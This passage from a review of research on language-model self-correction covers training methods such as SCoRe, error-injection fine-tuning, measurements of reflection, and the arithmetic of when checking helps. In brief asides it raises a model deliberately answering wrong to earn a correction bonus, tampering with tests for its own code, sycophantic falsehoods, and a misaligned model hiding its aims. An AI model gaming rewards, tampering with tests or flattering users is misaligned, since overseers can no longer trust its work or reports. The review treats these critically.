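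Imitation gives a model much less practice. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to predict each token of example texts, and polished examples contain no mistakes to recover from. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, compare this with a self-driving system that other researchers trained only on correct driving. On a real road, it drifted until it straddled the lane boundary because it had seen few examples of getting back to the middle. Its developers fixed this by randomly shifting the camera during training and teaching the system to steer back.

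### Imitating corrections

The equivalent for a language model would be to add corrections to the example texts. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tried this before developing their own method, SCoRe. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash solve mathematics problems, then told it that there might be an error in its solution and that it should correct any it found. The message was the same whether the solution was right or wrong.

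They then fine-tuned the model on its own corrections in two ways. One used only conversations in which the model had corrected a wrong answer. The other paired a wrong solution with a separate right solution to the same problem. They also tried adding examples with two right solutions, which should teach a model to leave right answers alone. Figures in the table are percentages of all problems.

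| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| Successful corrections and double right answers | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Wrong–right pairs | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Wrong–right pairs and double right answers | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
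| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

The successful corrections always change the answer, and the model trained on them changed even more right answers to wrong ones than before. After the last fine-tuning method, no answer went from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Kumar and colleagues call this "behavior collapse". A likely reason is that a model that can't tell its wrong answers from its right ones can still predict much of the training text by repeating itself.

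Fine-tuning had a second problem. As training went on, the model got better at correcting the first answers that the researchers had collected beforehand, but worse at correcting the new ones it was writing, because the training examples no longer matched its mistakes.

Reinforcement learning avoids that mismatch because the model trains on its own current attempts. But when Kumar and colleagues simply rewarded correct second answers, the model again learned to keep its first answer. On the training problems, a model can score equally well by correcting a wrong first answer or by getting the first answer right and repeating it.

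SCoRe makes repetition less rewarding, in two stages. The first stage rewards only the second answer and penalizes the model if its first answers stray from what the original model would have written. Since the model can't improve its first answer much, it has to improve on it. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus:

bonus = α × (r₂ − r₁)

Each r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α sets the size of the bonus. The table shows the total reward for both answers if α is 2.

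| First and second answers | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, right | 1 | 3 |
| Right, right | 2 | 2 |
| Right, wrong | 1 | −1 |

With this bonus, a model earns more for correcting a wrong answer than for being right both times, so it could gain by getting its first answer wrong on purpose. That apparently didn't happen, because first answers became more accurate.

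After SCoRe training, the model's second attempt raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, whereas before training it had lowered accuracy by 11.2. Of this 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from spoiling fewer right answers and 1.2 from fixing more wrong ones. On programming problems, the training helped Gemini 1.0 Pro both keep right answers and fix wrong ones, and the share of problems that the second attempt fixed rose from 7.9% to 15.2%.

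Kumar and colleagues also trained a version that was rewarded for a single answer. Its first answers were the most accurate of all, at 61.8%, but its accuracy fell to 59.4% on a second attempt, so training a model to answer better doesn't necessarily make it better at correcting itself.

In these experiments, the model was always instructed to look for errors before its second attempt, so SCoRe trained prompted self-monitoring. Training reasoning models comes closer to making checking a habit, because it rewards the answer at the end of one long response, and the model isn't told to recheck its work along the way.

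### Practice on inserted errors

Wu and colleagues tested whether a model could learn to interrupt itself without reinforcement learning. They used three small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and two simple tasks, multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. One version of each model trained only on correct step-by-step solutions. The other trained on a set in which a fifth of the solutions contained one to four inserted errors. The words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step followed each error. The researchers trained this second version to produce these words and the correct step, but not the error.

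The extra training raised accuracy by less than 5 percentage points on multiplication. On Sudoku it added about 10 points for two of the models and nothing for the third.

To find out why, the researchers gave the models solutions that stopped right after an error and had the models continue them. Some errors were inserted, like those in the training examples. Others were natural errors, made by the version trained on correct solutions. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 noticed 94% of inserted errors but only 8% of natural ones. On multiplication, Gemma 3 noticed 83% of inserted errors and 20% of natural ones. Qwen2.5 did better on multiplication, noticing 78% of natural errors, but it corrected only 40% of them. When a model acknowledged an error but failed to correct it, it almost always repeated the same wrong step.

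The inserted errors resembled natural ones. For multiplication, the researchers generated 10,000 errors at each point where a model had naturally gone wrong, and in at least 95% of cases one of them matched the model's error exactly. But the program inserted errors at random, mostly in steps the model would have got right, whereas natural errors occur in the calculations a model finds hard.

This suggests that the models may have learned to detect inserted errors by comparing each step with the one they would have written, although Wu and colleagues didn't test this explanation. That comparison would miss a natural error, because the wrong step is the one the model would have written. The same explanation would account for why the models repeated their errors after admitting them.

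Wu and colleagues first suspected that checking a multiplication step is as hard as doing it. But a Sudoku move is easy to check against the rules, and the models still missed most natural errors there. The researchers conclude that training has to use a model's own mistakes, as reinforcement learning does. They didn't train a model that way on these tasks, so their evidence is indirect. They also didn't penalize a model for admitting an error it hadn't made, as long as its next step was right, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

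Their result is a reason to be cautious about Tsui's fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of reasoning with corrections, because Tsui measured the benefit on planted errors.

### Learning when to use an existing ability

If reinforcement learning creates a habit of checking, it might teach models how to check or only when to check. Two studies of models' activations suggest that part of what checking requires is already present before this training starts.

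*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies backtracking, in which a model drops a line of reasoning and tries another. The researchers compared the base model Llama 3.1 8B with a reasoning model DeepSeek made from it. They gave both models the same reasoning texts and recorded the activations about 8 to 13 tokens before each point where the text backtracked. For each model, they computed a direction by taking the difference between these activations and the average.

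Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model as it wrote made it produce many more words like "wait" and "hmm". Adding it to the base model had no such effect. The base model therefore already represented something that precedes backtracking, and the later training apparently connected it to backtracking.

The direction may not represent an error. It was often active when no backtracking followed, and the model sometimes backtracked when it was inactive. Adding random noise to the activations also produced some extra "waits". Ward and colleagues studied only one reasoning model and believe they found only part of the mechanism.

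Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to rebuild reasoning models out of base models. They sorted the sentences in a reasoning model's output into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category, they found a vector that pushes the base model toward that kind of step. The base model then solved problems while the reasoning model ran alongside it. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add.

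If reasoning training mostly teaches timing, this hybrid should perform nearly as well as the reasoning model. How close it came depended on the kind of training. The table shows accuracy on one set of mathematics problems, and the last column shows how much of the gap between the base and reasoning models the hybrid closed.

| Base model and training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Gap closed |
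|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, reinforcement learning | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation of DeepSeek-R1 | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, imitation of DeepSeek-R1 | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |

Across three sets of problems, the hybrids closed about 76% of the gap for the four models trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11% for the four trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, and that imitation also teaches it new ones.

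The hybrids had a good deal of help from the reasoning model. The researchers used it to find where the base model was about to diverge from it, and they had fitted the vectors to its next tokens. Still, random vectors at the same points made the hybrids worse than the base models, so the content of the vectors mattered. All four models trained by reinforcement learning came from one project, Open-Reasoner-Zero, which limits how far the result generalizes. The categories also covered every kind of reasoning step, so the 76% doesn't measure checking in particular.

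The two studies don't fit together easily. Ward's reasoning model was one of those trained by imitation, and Venhoff's hybrid of the same pair of models closed almost none of the gap. Both results could be right if imitation taught the model many new skills but tied one of them, backtracking, to a signal the model already had.

A model that has an ability but hasn't learned when to use it resembles a child with a production deficiency. Training may fix the problem more durably in models, though. The children whom Keeney and colleagues taught to whisper often stopped once whispering was optional, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model itself, so the behavior doesn't depend on a reminder.

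### Does the visible checking change anything?

Reasoning models write as if they were checking their answers. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how often this apparent checking changes the answer. They collected 3,427 responses to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models and had another model mark each possible final answer in a response. They counted everything after the first such answer as reflection.

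More than 90% of reflections either repeated the previous answer or replaced a right answer with another right one. Usually, fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Reflection took up 17% to 48% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

These numbers make checking look less useful than it is. If 80% of first answers are right, even a perfect checker will mostly confirm them. A fairer measure is the share of errors that reflection removes. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, so the later reasoning had removed about a fifth of the errors. That is a modest gain for about 30% of the tokens, but it might be worthwhile to a user who needs a right answer.

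Kang and colleagues also tested what models learn from reflection in their training examples. They cut the same kind of reasoning text at different points, from after the first candidate answer to after the sixth, and fine-tuned two models on each version. Models trained on the longest version scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the shortest, but 3.75 points of the gain came from better first answers and only 0.3 from better reflection. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on two other models. Their first answers improved by 7.7 and 4.6 points, while the benefit of reflection grew by 0.1 and 0.3.

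Adding more successful corrections to the examples didn't help either. After a wrong answer, the next answer was right only about 4% to 6% of the time, whether none of the examples contained a successful correction or all of them did. This agrees with the failures of imitation that Kumar's and Wu's groups found.

None of this rules out a habit of checking before the first answer. If a model catches an arithmetic slip halfway through a solution, Kang's method counts the result as a good first answer. Such checks could explain some of the improvement in first answers.

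Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, looked at whole responses instead. GPT-4o labeled 15,282 responses from 15 models, including some that also process images, for nine kinds of behavior. Self-correction appeared in 21% to 55% of responses from reasoning models, depending on the benchmark, and in 3% to 15% from comparable models without reasoning training. The researchers then computed what they call lift:

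lift = share right when the behavior is present − share right when it is absent

For text-only models, self-correction had a lift of 12 percentage points and considering alternative hypotheses a lift of 1. Expressing uncertainty, which reasoning training also made much more common, had a lift of −14. Confidence that matched the strength of the reasoning had one of the highest lifts, 80 points, but reasoning training hardly changed how often it occurred.

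The 80-point figure is somewhat suspect because GPT-4o saw the correct answer when it labeled each response, and a confident response probably looks better reasoned to a judge who knows it is right. Responses with this label were right 99.6% of the time, which is hard to believe if the label depended only on the reasoning. Nyandwi and colleagues point out that GPT-4o rarely gave the label to lucky guesses, but it also saw the correct answer when it decided which guesses were lucky.

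The low lift of self-correction is misleading in the other direction, because models make more mistakes on hard questions and can correct themselves only after making a mistake. To remove this effect, the researchers had Qwen3-4B answer each of 250 mathematics questions eight times and compared answers to the same question. Responses with a self-correction were right more often than those without one, by 27 percentage points in the reasoning version of the model and 8 in the ordinary version. This doesn't prove that the corrections caused the right answers, but it is the best evidence in these studies that they help.

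Reasoning models also did better after going wrong, at least in mathematics. When GPT-4o found a flaw in a response to a standard set of mathematics problems, reasoning models still reached the right answer 41% of the time, compared with 18% for other models. On a logic benchmark, reasoning models did so 11% of the time and other models 25%. The researchers call this recovery, but they count lucky guesses as flaws. A lucky guess is right by definition, so some of the recoveries involved no correction.

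### Thinking aloud, in people and models

If models learned to check from rewards for verifiable answers, they might check mostly where answers are verifiable. Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence of this in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*. They collected 192,212 reasoning texts from 18 models, along with 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud. The people and 15 of the models worked on the same 30 problems. GPT-4.1 labeled the transcripts for 28 elements of reasoning, including five metacognitive controls: awareness of one's own abilities, awareness of the situation, choice of strategy, management of goals, and evaluation of progress.

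These controls made up 25% of people's reasoning when they got a problem wrong and 17% when they got it right. The difference came mainly from remarks about themselves, such as saying they weren't good at this type of problem. In the models, the share didn't differ significantly between right and wrong answers.

People who got a problem wrong did about as much monitoring as those who got it right, and much less of everything else. Their percentage for monitoring is higher because it is a share of everything GPT-4.1 labeled, and most other elements became rarer in wrong answers. The average scores for the five controls, which Li and colleagues adjusted for length, add up to 3.72 for people's right answers and 3.44 for their wrong ones. A remark about being bad at such problems may also be a feeling of knowing that came before any error, and it doesn't help locate one.

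Failure is still easier to see in people's transcripts than in models'. People's reasoning was much less coherent when they were wrong, while models' reasoning was almost as coherent as when they were right. But models devoted a 71% smaller share of their reasoning to verifying steps when they were wrong. This might be because skipping checks causes errors, or because models check less on problems they can't solve.

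Ten of the 30 problems were story problems with definite answers, ten asked for a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten were open-ended case analyses. In one of the diagnosis problems, a close friend takes a day or two to answer texts, and the solver has to explain why and suggest what to do. Models verified steps and evaluated their progress much less on the open-ended problems than on the story problems, while people did so about equally on both. Compared with the story problems, the open-ended problems also led people to refer to their goals and their own limits slightly more, and models to do so less.

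Li and colleagues attribute this to training on answers that a program can check. That explanation fits how reinforcement learning works, but the comparison can't establish it because all the models had some form of reasoning training. The study used only ten problems of each kind, and people leave well-practiced steps unspoken when they think aloud. The models were all open-weight, dated from 2025 or earlier, and had at most 70 billion parameters, except for DeepSeek-R1.

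The researchers then told 15 models which steps to take on each type of problem, based on the order of steps in successful reasoning. For a dilemma, they told the model to identify the conflicting values, propose ways to resolve the conflict, and then work out where each would lead. The five most capable models gained 9.7 percentage points on open-ended problems and 18.8 on dilemmas. The five least capable lost 3.6 points across all types of problem. The stronger models evidently had useful abilities they didn't use unprompted, though much of the guidance concerned planning rather than checking.

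### What better checking might do for alignment

A habit of checking that extended to open-ended questions could also help with AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Developers plan to use models for alignment research, where a plausible but wrong argument can mislead people who lack the time to find its flaw. A model that kept track of which arguments address which objections, and rechecked the doubtful ones, would mislead them less. Checking might also make a model's behavior more consistent. For example, a model about to tamper with the tests for its own code might notice that this goes against most of its instructions.

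Training models to check their own work has risks. Better checking would make models more capable in general, which could bring dangerous systems sooner. It also wouldn't give a model good aims, and a model with bad aims would pursue them more competently and might hide them better.

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, could also limit the benefit. When training rewards responses that people like, a flattering falsehood isn't a mistake by the standard the model has learned. Better checking might then greatly improve a model's code, where tests expose errors, but do little for its conversation. If users prefer agreement, a check that replaces a welcome falsehood with an unwelcome fact lowers the reward, so training will make such checks rarer.

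## When does asking a model to check improve its answers?

Asking a model to check its answers can lower its accuracy even when the check finds errors. Kumar and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to correct its solutions without first training it to do so, and it spoiled more answers than it fixed. Others have reported large gains from similar requests, and researchers have argued since 2023 about which result is typical.

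### The dispute over self-correction

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had a model write a draft, criticize it and rewrite it, up to four times. They tried this with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on seven tasks, and scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average. The largest gains came on tasks where answers vary in quality rather than being simply right or wrong. In conversation, evaluators preferred GPT-4's revised replies to its first ones about 75% of the time.

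The method barely changed accuracy on grade-school mathematics. GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%, and GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1%. A quarter of ChatGPT's solutions were wrong, but its feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of all its solutions, so it must have approved at least three-quarters of the wrong ones.

Some other studies had also reported gains on reasoning problems. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced those gains to the use of answer keys. In the earlier studies, a program compared each answer with the key and stopped the correction once the answer was right, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. Huang and colleagues repeated the tests with and without the key. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

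| Model and questions | First answer | Corrected, with the key | One round, no key | Two rounds, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama 2 70B, mathematics | 62.0 | Not tested | 43.5 | 36.5 |

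The common-sense questions were multiple-choice, which makes the answer key even more helpful. A model told that its answer is wrong can rule out that option and guess again.

The best wording for the request depended on the task. Huang and colleagues tried three requests on Llama 2. The request "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation" did the least harm in mathematics, where accuracy was 58% after one round, and the most harm on the common-sense questions, where accuracy fell from 64% to 24%.

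Huang and colleagues also found two unfair comparisons in earlier work. In one, Self-Refine asked ChatGPT to write a sentence containing up to 30 given words, and revision raised its score from 44 to 67. When they stated the requirements more fully in the first prompt, first drafts scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1. The original gain had come from giving the model requirements during revision that the first prompt should have included.

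The other unfairness is that checking requires running the model several times. Self-consistency, a simple alternative, takes the most common of several independent answers. With nine answers each, self-consistency solved 88.2% of the mathematics problems and a debate among copies of the same model solved 83.0%.

A model that revises badly may be failing to find its errors or failing to fix them. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested the two separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for tasks such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects. Human annotators agreed almost perfectly for most of these tasks on where the first mistake was, but GPT-4, the best model, identified it only 53% of the time.

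The researchers then gave PaLM 2 the location of the mistake. The model rewrote that step until it produced something different, then continued from there. This fixed 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with 5% to 22% when the researchers picked the step at random. Much of the improvement came from the procedure itself, which forced the model to abandon the bad step.

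Error locations are less useful when the model guesses them itself. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, GPT-3.5 fixed 27% of its errors without a hint but 16% when the prompt included its own guess about where the mistake was. Claude 3 Haiku's rate fell from 29% to 13%. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggle to locate the mistake in a student's work even when they can see a correct solution.

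The 2024 survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues) found no major study in which prompting alone produced reliable self-correction on general tasks under fair conditions. Many of the positive results relied on answer keys or weak first prompts. In Self-Refine, for example, the correction prompt had suitable instructions, but some examples in the first prompt had the wrong target labels.

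The survey did find exceptions. If a user asks for politicians born in New York, a model can check each name on its list separately, which is easier than producing the list. Self-correction also worked with reliable outside feedback, such as the results of running code, and after training on large sets of corrections.

### Adding up gains and losses

Much of this disagreement comes down to arithmetic. Suppose a model gets a share p of questions right at first. It then flags a share H of its wrong answers and a share F of its right ones, and changes only the answers it has flagged. If it fixes a share r of the flagged wrong answers and spoils a share q of the flagged right ones, then

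gain = (1 − p) × H × r

loss = p × F × q

The gain is larger than the loss whenever p is below the break-even point:

break-even p = (H × r) / (H × r + F × q)

In the trivia experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma rejected 32% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones. We use these as flag rates and assume that the model fixes 35% of the wrong answers it flags and spoils 90% of the right ones it flags, since a model that replaces a right answer will usually end up with a wrong one. The table shows what happens to 1,000 answers.

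| First accuracy | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75.5% | 27.4 | 13.6 | +13.8 |
| 86.2% | 15.5 | 15.5 | 0 |
| 95% | 5.6 | 17.1 | −11.5 |

The same check raises accuracy by about 1.4 percentage points when a model starts at 75.5%, but lowers it by more than a point when the model starts at 95%, because a more accurate model has fewer errors to fix and more right answers to lose. The check stops helping at a starting accuracy of 86%. Halving the false alarms would raise that threshold to 93%, and so would doubling the share of flagged errors that the model fixes.

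Telling the model to look harder for errors could make its answers worse. Suppose a stricter instruction lowers the model's criterion for flagging an answer without improving its discrimination, so that it flags 10% of right answers. With the same d′, it would then flag about 62% of wrong answers, nearly twice as many as before. At 75.5% accuracy, it would gain 5.3 points by correcting wrong answers and lose 6.8 by changing right ones. Theron found similar harm from doubt inserted after sound reasoning steps.

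Gemma's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%, above the 76.9% that the formula predicts. About two-thirds of the difference came from something the formula ignores, which is that Gemma changed some errors it had endorsed. The rest suggests that it was too pessimistic to assume Gemma would spoil 90% of the right answers it flagged.

The example also holds the flag rates fixed while accuracy varies. A model that gets 95% of questions right may be better at recognizing right answers, so researchers need to measure the rates for each model and task.

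### Keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made such measurements in *Confidence v.s. Critique*. They call the share of right answers that a model keeps its confidence level (CL), and the share of wrong answers that it fixes its critique score (CS). Accuracy after the second attempt is then

second accuracy = first accuracy × CL + (1 − first accuracy) × CS

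This is the same calculation as before, with CL = 1 − F × q and CS = H × r. The table gives the results, in percentages, for some of the 11 models on grade-school mathematics, along with the break-even point calculated from the rates.

| Model | First accuracy | Second accuracy | Right answers kept | Wrong answers fixed | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 9B | 64.9 | 63.7 | 87.9 | 19.0 | 61 |
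| Llama 3 8B | 71.0 | 78.1 | 91.7 | 44.9 | 84 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.3 | 84.0 | 95.6 | 33.8 | 88 |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.7 | 92.7 | 97.3 | 48.1 | 95 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6 | 92.1 | 96.8 | 23.9 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.7 | 95.9 | 99.9 | 7.5 | 99 |

A model's initial accuracy alone doesn't determine whether checking helps. GLM-4 started at 65% and got worse because it changed an eighth of its right answers. Qwen started at 96% and improved by only 0.2 points, because it kept nearly all of its right answers.

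In these tests, the researchers simply asked the question again. They also gave Llama 3 8B two other prompts, one that stressed confidence in right answers and one that encouraged it to find errors. On average across three sets of questions, the prompt to find errors raised the share of wrong answers fixed from 29% to 49% but lowered the share of right answers kept from 91% to 68%.

If the first answers were the same, looking for errors lowered accuracy on all three sets, judging by those rates. In mathematics, it would have fallen from 71% to about 69%, whereas asking again raised it to 78%. The prompt that stressed confidence kept more right answers but fixed fewer wrong ones. This looks like the shift in criterion that a stricter instruction would cause, though the researchers didn't measure flagging an answer separately from changing it.

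Training can produce extreme versions of the same trade-off. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on yes-or-no questions, each paired with a first answer. When all the first answers were wrong, the model learned to reverse its answer almost every time, fixing 99% of its wrong answers but keeping only 1% of its right ones. When they were all right, it kept 99% of its right answers and fixed 1% of its wrong ones. With a mixture, it kept 84% of its right answers and fixed 58% of its wrong ones, which raised accuracy from 62% to 74%. The model needed examples of both kinds to learn that whether to change an answer depends on the answer itself.

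*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) applies this formula to repeated rounds of checking, assuming that both rates stay constant. Accuracy then moves toward the break-even point, whether it starts above or below it. In the example with Gemma's flag rates, accuracy would rise from 75.5% toward 86% or fall from 95% toward 86%. The errors that remain after several rounds are probably the hardest to fix, so real gains may stop sooner.

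### More elaborate checks

Methods that do more than ask the model again can get better results. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these methods across a range of models on its benchmark, CorrectBench, using about 100 questions from each of seven collections. The table gives average scores for methods that used no outside tools.

| Method | Grade-school mathematics | Harder mathematics | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
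|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 86.5 | 75.1 | 18.6 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, no check | 92.0 | 72.6 | 16.5 |
| Self-Refine | 91.7 | 81.8 | 40.7 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 92.2 | 79.3 | 37.4 |
| Reflexion, without its tools | 67.6 | 65.0 | 19.3 |

The gains in science are the most striking but the least convincing, because the models' first answers scored below the 25% expected from guessing on GPQA questions, which normally have four options. There was probably a problem with the baseline prompt or the scoring. If so, part of the gain may come from a weak first prompt, as it did in Self-Refine's sentence-writing task.

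On grade-school mathematics, reasoning step by step before answering worked about as well as either successful method of checking. On the harder problems it worked less well, and checking added 4 to 7 points. Checking also takes more computation. In a separate comparison on 150 problems, Chain-of-Verification, in which a model writes and answers questions to check its draft, raised accuracy from 68.5% to 75.0% but used about two and a half times as many tokens.

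Tie and colleagues also tested Chain-of-Verification on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Overall, it corrected 40.8% of the wrong answers and made 7.5% of the right ones wrong. At those rates, checking improves accuracy only when the model initially gets fewer than about 84% of answers right.

| Questions | Claude's first accuracy | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Change the rates imply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
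| GPQA | 32% | 31.6% | 8.1% | +19 points |
| AQUA (algebra) | 81% | 36.0% | 8.0% | +0.2 points |
| HotpotQA (general knowledge) | 88% | 52.1% | 6.7% | +0.2 points |

Claude fixed more than half of its errors on HotpotQA, but accuracy would barely have changed because there were far more right answers than wrong ones. A user who sees only the fixed answers would greatly overestimate how well the method works.

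### Do stronger models fix fewer of their errors?

A stronger model has fewer errors to fix, and those that remain may be harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* calls this the accuracy–correction paradox. On 500 of the more complex grade-school problems, a DeepSeek model got 94% right and, when asked to verify its solutions, fixed 17% of its errors. GPT-3.5 got 66% right and fixed 27% of its errors, and Claude 3 Haiku got 70% right and fixed 29%.

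The paper suggests that stronger models make "deeper" errors. It attributes 62% of GPT-3.5's errors to slips in calculation, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's, and attributes more of DeepSeek's to misreading the problem or reasoning badly. That would match the difference between slips and mistakes in people. But each model classified its own errors, and a model that can't find an error can't be relied on to classify it correctly.

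DeepSeek made only 30 errors and fixed 5 of them. The 95% confidence interval for its correction rate is 6% to 35%, which includes the rates of both other models, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Yang and colleagues' results offer a broader test, covering three sets of questions and four pairs of models: a smaller and a larger model from each of three families, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. The stronger model fixed a smaller share of its errors in only 5 of the 12 comparisons, including 3 of the 4 in mathematics. GPT-4 Turbo fixed a smaller share than GPT-3.5 Turbo in mathematics (24% against 34%) but a much larger share on a broad test of academic knowledge (50% against 21%). The paradox may hold for grade-school mathematics, where a strong model's few remaining errors are unusual, but it isn't a general rule.

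Stronger models have less room for false alarms even without the paradox. At DeepSeek's accuracy and correction rate, a check helps only if it spoils fewer than 1.1% of the right answers. For GPT-3.5, the limit is almost 14%. The study gave models only their wrong answers to correct, so it can't show whether either model would have stayed within its limit.

### People and models on a second attempt

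People face the same trade-off when they revise, and seem to handle it better. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) at Amazon gave people and models the same tasks and instructions for a second attempt, a setup they call the Human–LLM Reflection Framework.

The participants were crowdworkers in India with at least a high-school education, and about five worked on each item. In the first task, they guessed the rating, from 1 to 10, that went with a film review. In the second, they saw a mathematics question with one answer selected, which was sometimes wrong, and chose which of four explanations had led to that answer. In the third, they answered questions about the order of events in a story.

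For the ratings, the table gives the mean squared error, so lower is better and a guess off by two counts four times as much as a guess off by one. The other columns give the percentage right. Each cell shows the first attempt and then the second.

| | Film ratings (error) | Matching explanations | Order of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, on average | 2.43 → 2.00 | 83.0 → 88.0 | 38.2 → 40.0 |
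| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.59 → 2.06 | 82.9 → 81.5 | 53.6 → 54.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.79 → 1.94 | 94.8 → 95.3 | 53.6 → 52.0 |
| GPT-4o | 1.76 → 2.02 | 80.1 → 78.7 | 52.8 → 52.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.01 → 2.24 | 77.6 → 77.5 | 49.2 → 48.4 |
| Mistral Large | 1.76 → 1.86 | 75.0 → 74.3 | 45.6 → 46.4 |

People improved on all three tasks. The models' performance hardly changed on the two tasks with objective answers, and all five models got worse at rating reviews. People made fewer changes than the models, and a larger share of their changes were improvements.

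Some results weaken this contrast between people and models. People's first ratings were the least accurate, so they had the most room to improve, and their second ratings were still less accurate than the first ratings of four of the models. In ordering events, people gained 1.8 points and Claude 1.2. People had the clearest advantage in matching explanations, where they started level with Claude and finished 6.5 points ahead.

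The second prompt presented the earlier answer as "another annotator's", asked the participant to agree or disagree, and said agreement wasn't required. The experiment therefore measures revision of an answer that seems to be someone else's, the condition in which Tsui's models were more likely to correct errors. The instructions may also have hurt the models' performance. When Tao and colleagues told models to change a rating only if they found a specific error, the models made far fewer changes and did less harm, though still some.

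Tao and colleagues also swapped answers between participants. On nearly every task, people improved other people's and models' answers, or at least did no net harm. Models usually made each other's film ratings worse. They improved people's ratings, but those had larger errors to begin with, so moving them toward a model's usual guess was enough to help.

### Is revision just another attempt?

Tao and colleagues conclude that when a model seems to reflect on its answer, it is mostly generating another one much as it generated the first. To test this, they had each model make its second attempt ten times with its first answer in view and ten times without. On matching explanations, seeing the first answer made Claude slightly worse and made no significant difference to the other four models. On film ratings, it made all five worse.

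They explain these results by arguing that a model's first answer comes from the question and the model's existing knowledge, so showing the model that answer gives it no new information about what is correct. The second answer should therefore be no better on average. Only something from outside, such as a test result or a remark that the answer is wrong, can add information.

The argument that checking can't help without outside information would be right for a perfect reasoner, who draws every conclusion from the available facts at once. Real reasoners miss some conclusions, so they can catch mistakes without learning anything new about the world, as when someone multiplies two numbers and then divides to check the result. The argument also implies that people can't gain from revising their answers without outside information, but Tao and colleagues report that people in their study did.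 The difference between people and models here must therefore lie in how they use a second look.

The researchers compared second attempts with and without the first answer only for models, so we can't tell whether people improved because they saw their earlier answer or because they did the task again.

In the paper's table of tests, Claude did better on the order of events when it was shown its first answer (54.8% right) than on a fresh attempt (53.0%). The difference remains significant after a correction for the table's 15 tests, which contradicts the paper's statement that revision never significantly beat a fresh attempt. The gain is small, but the information argument implies there should be none.

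Gemma's improvement on trivia is a larger counterexample. Luck in sampling can't explain it, because Gemma always produced the most probable next token. But it could still be a kind of re-generation, because the second prompt differed from the first, and a different prompt can produce a better answer even if the model doesn't use its earlier one. Asking for a second answer under the new instructions, without showing the first, would test whether the improvement depends on seeing the earlier answer.

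Models change wrong answers more often than right ones. In the explanation task, they were between 3 and 21 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, which Tao and colleagues take as evidence that models detect their errors. But a similar pattern would appear if models just answered the questions afresh, because their wrong answers tend to fall on questions where they are unsure, and a second attempt at those often gives a different answer.

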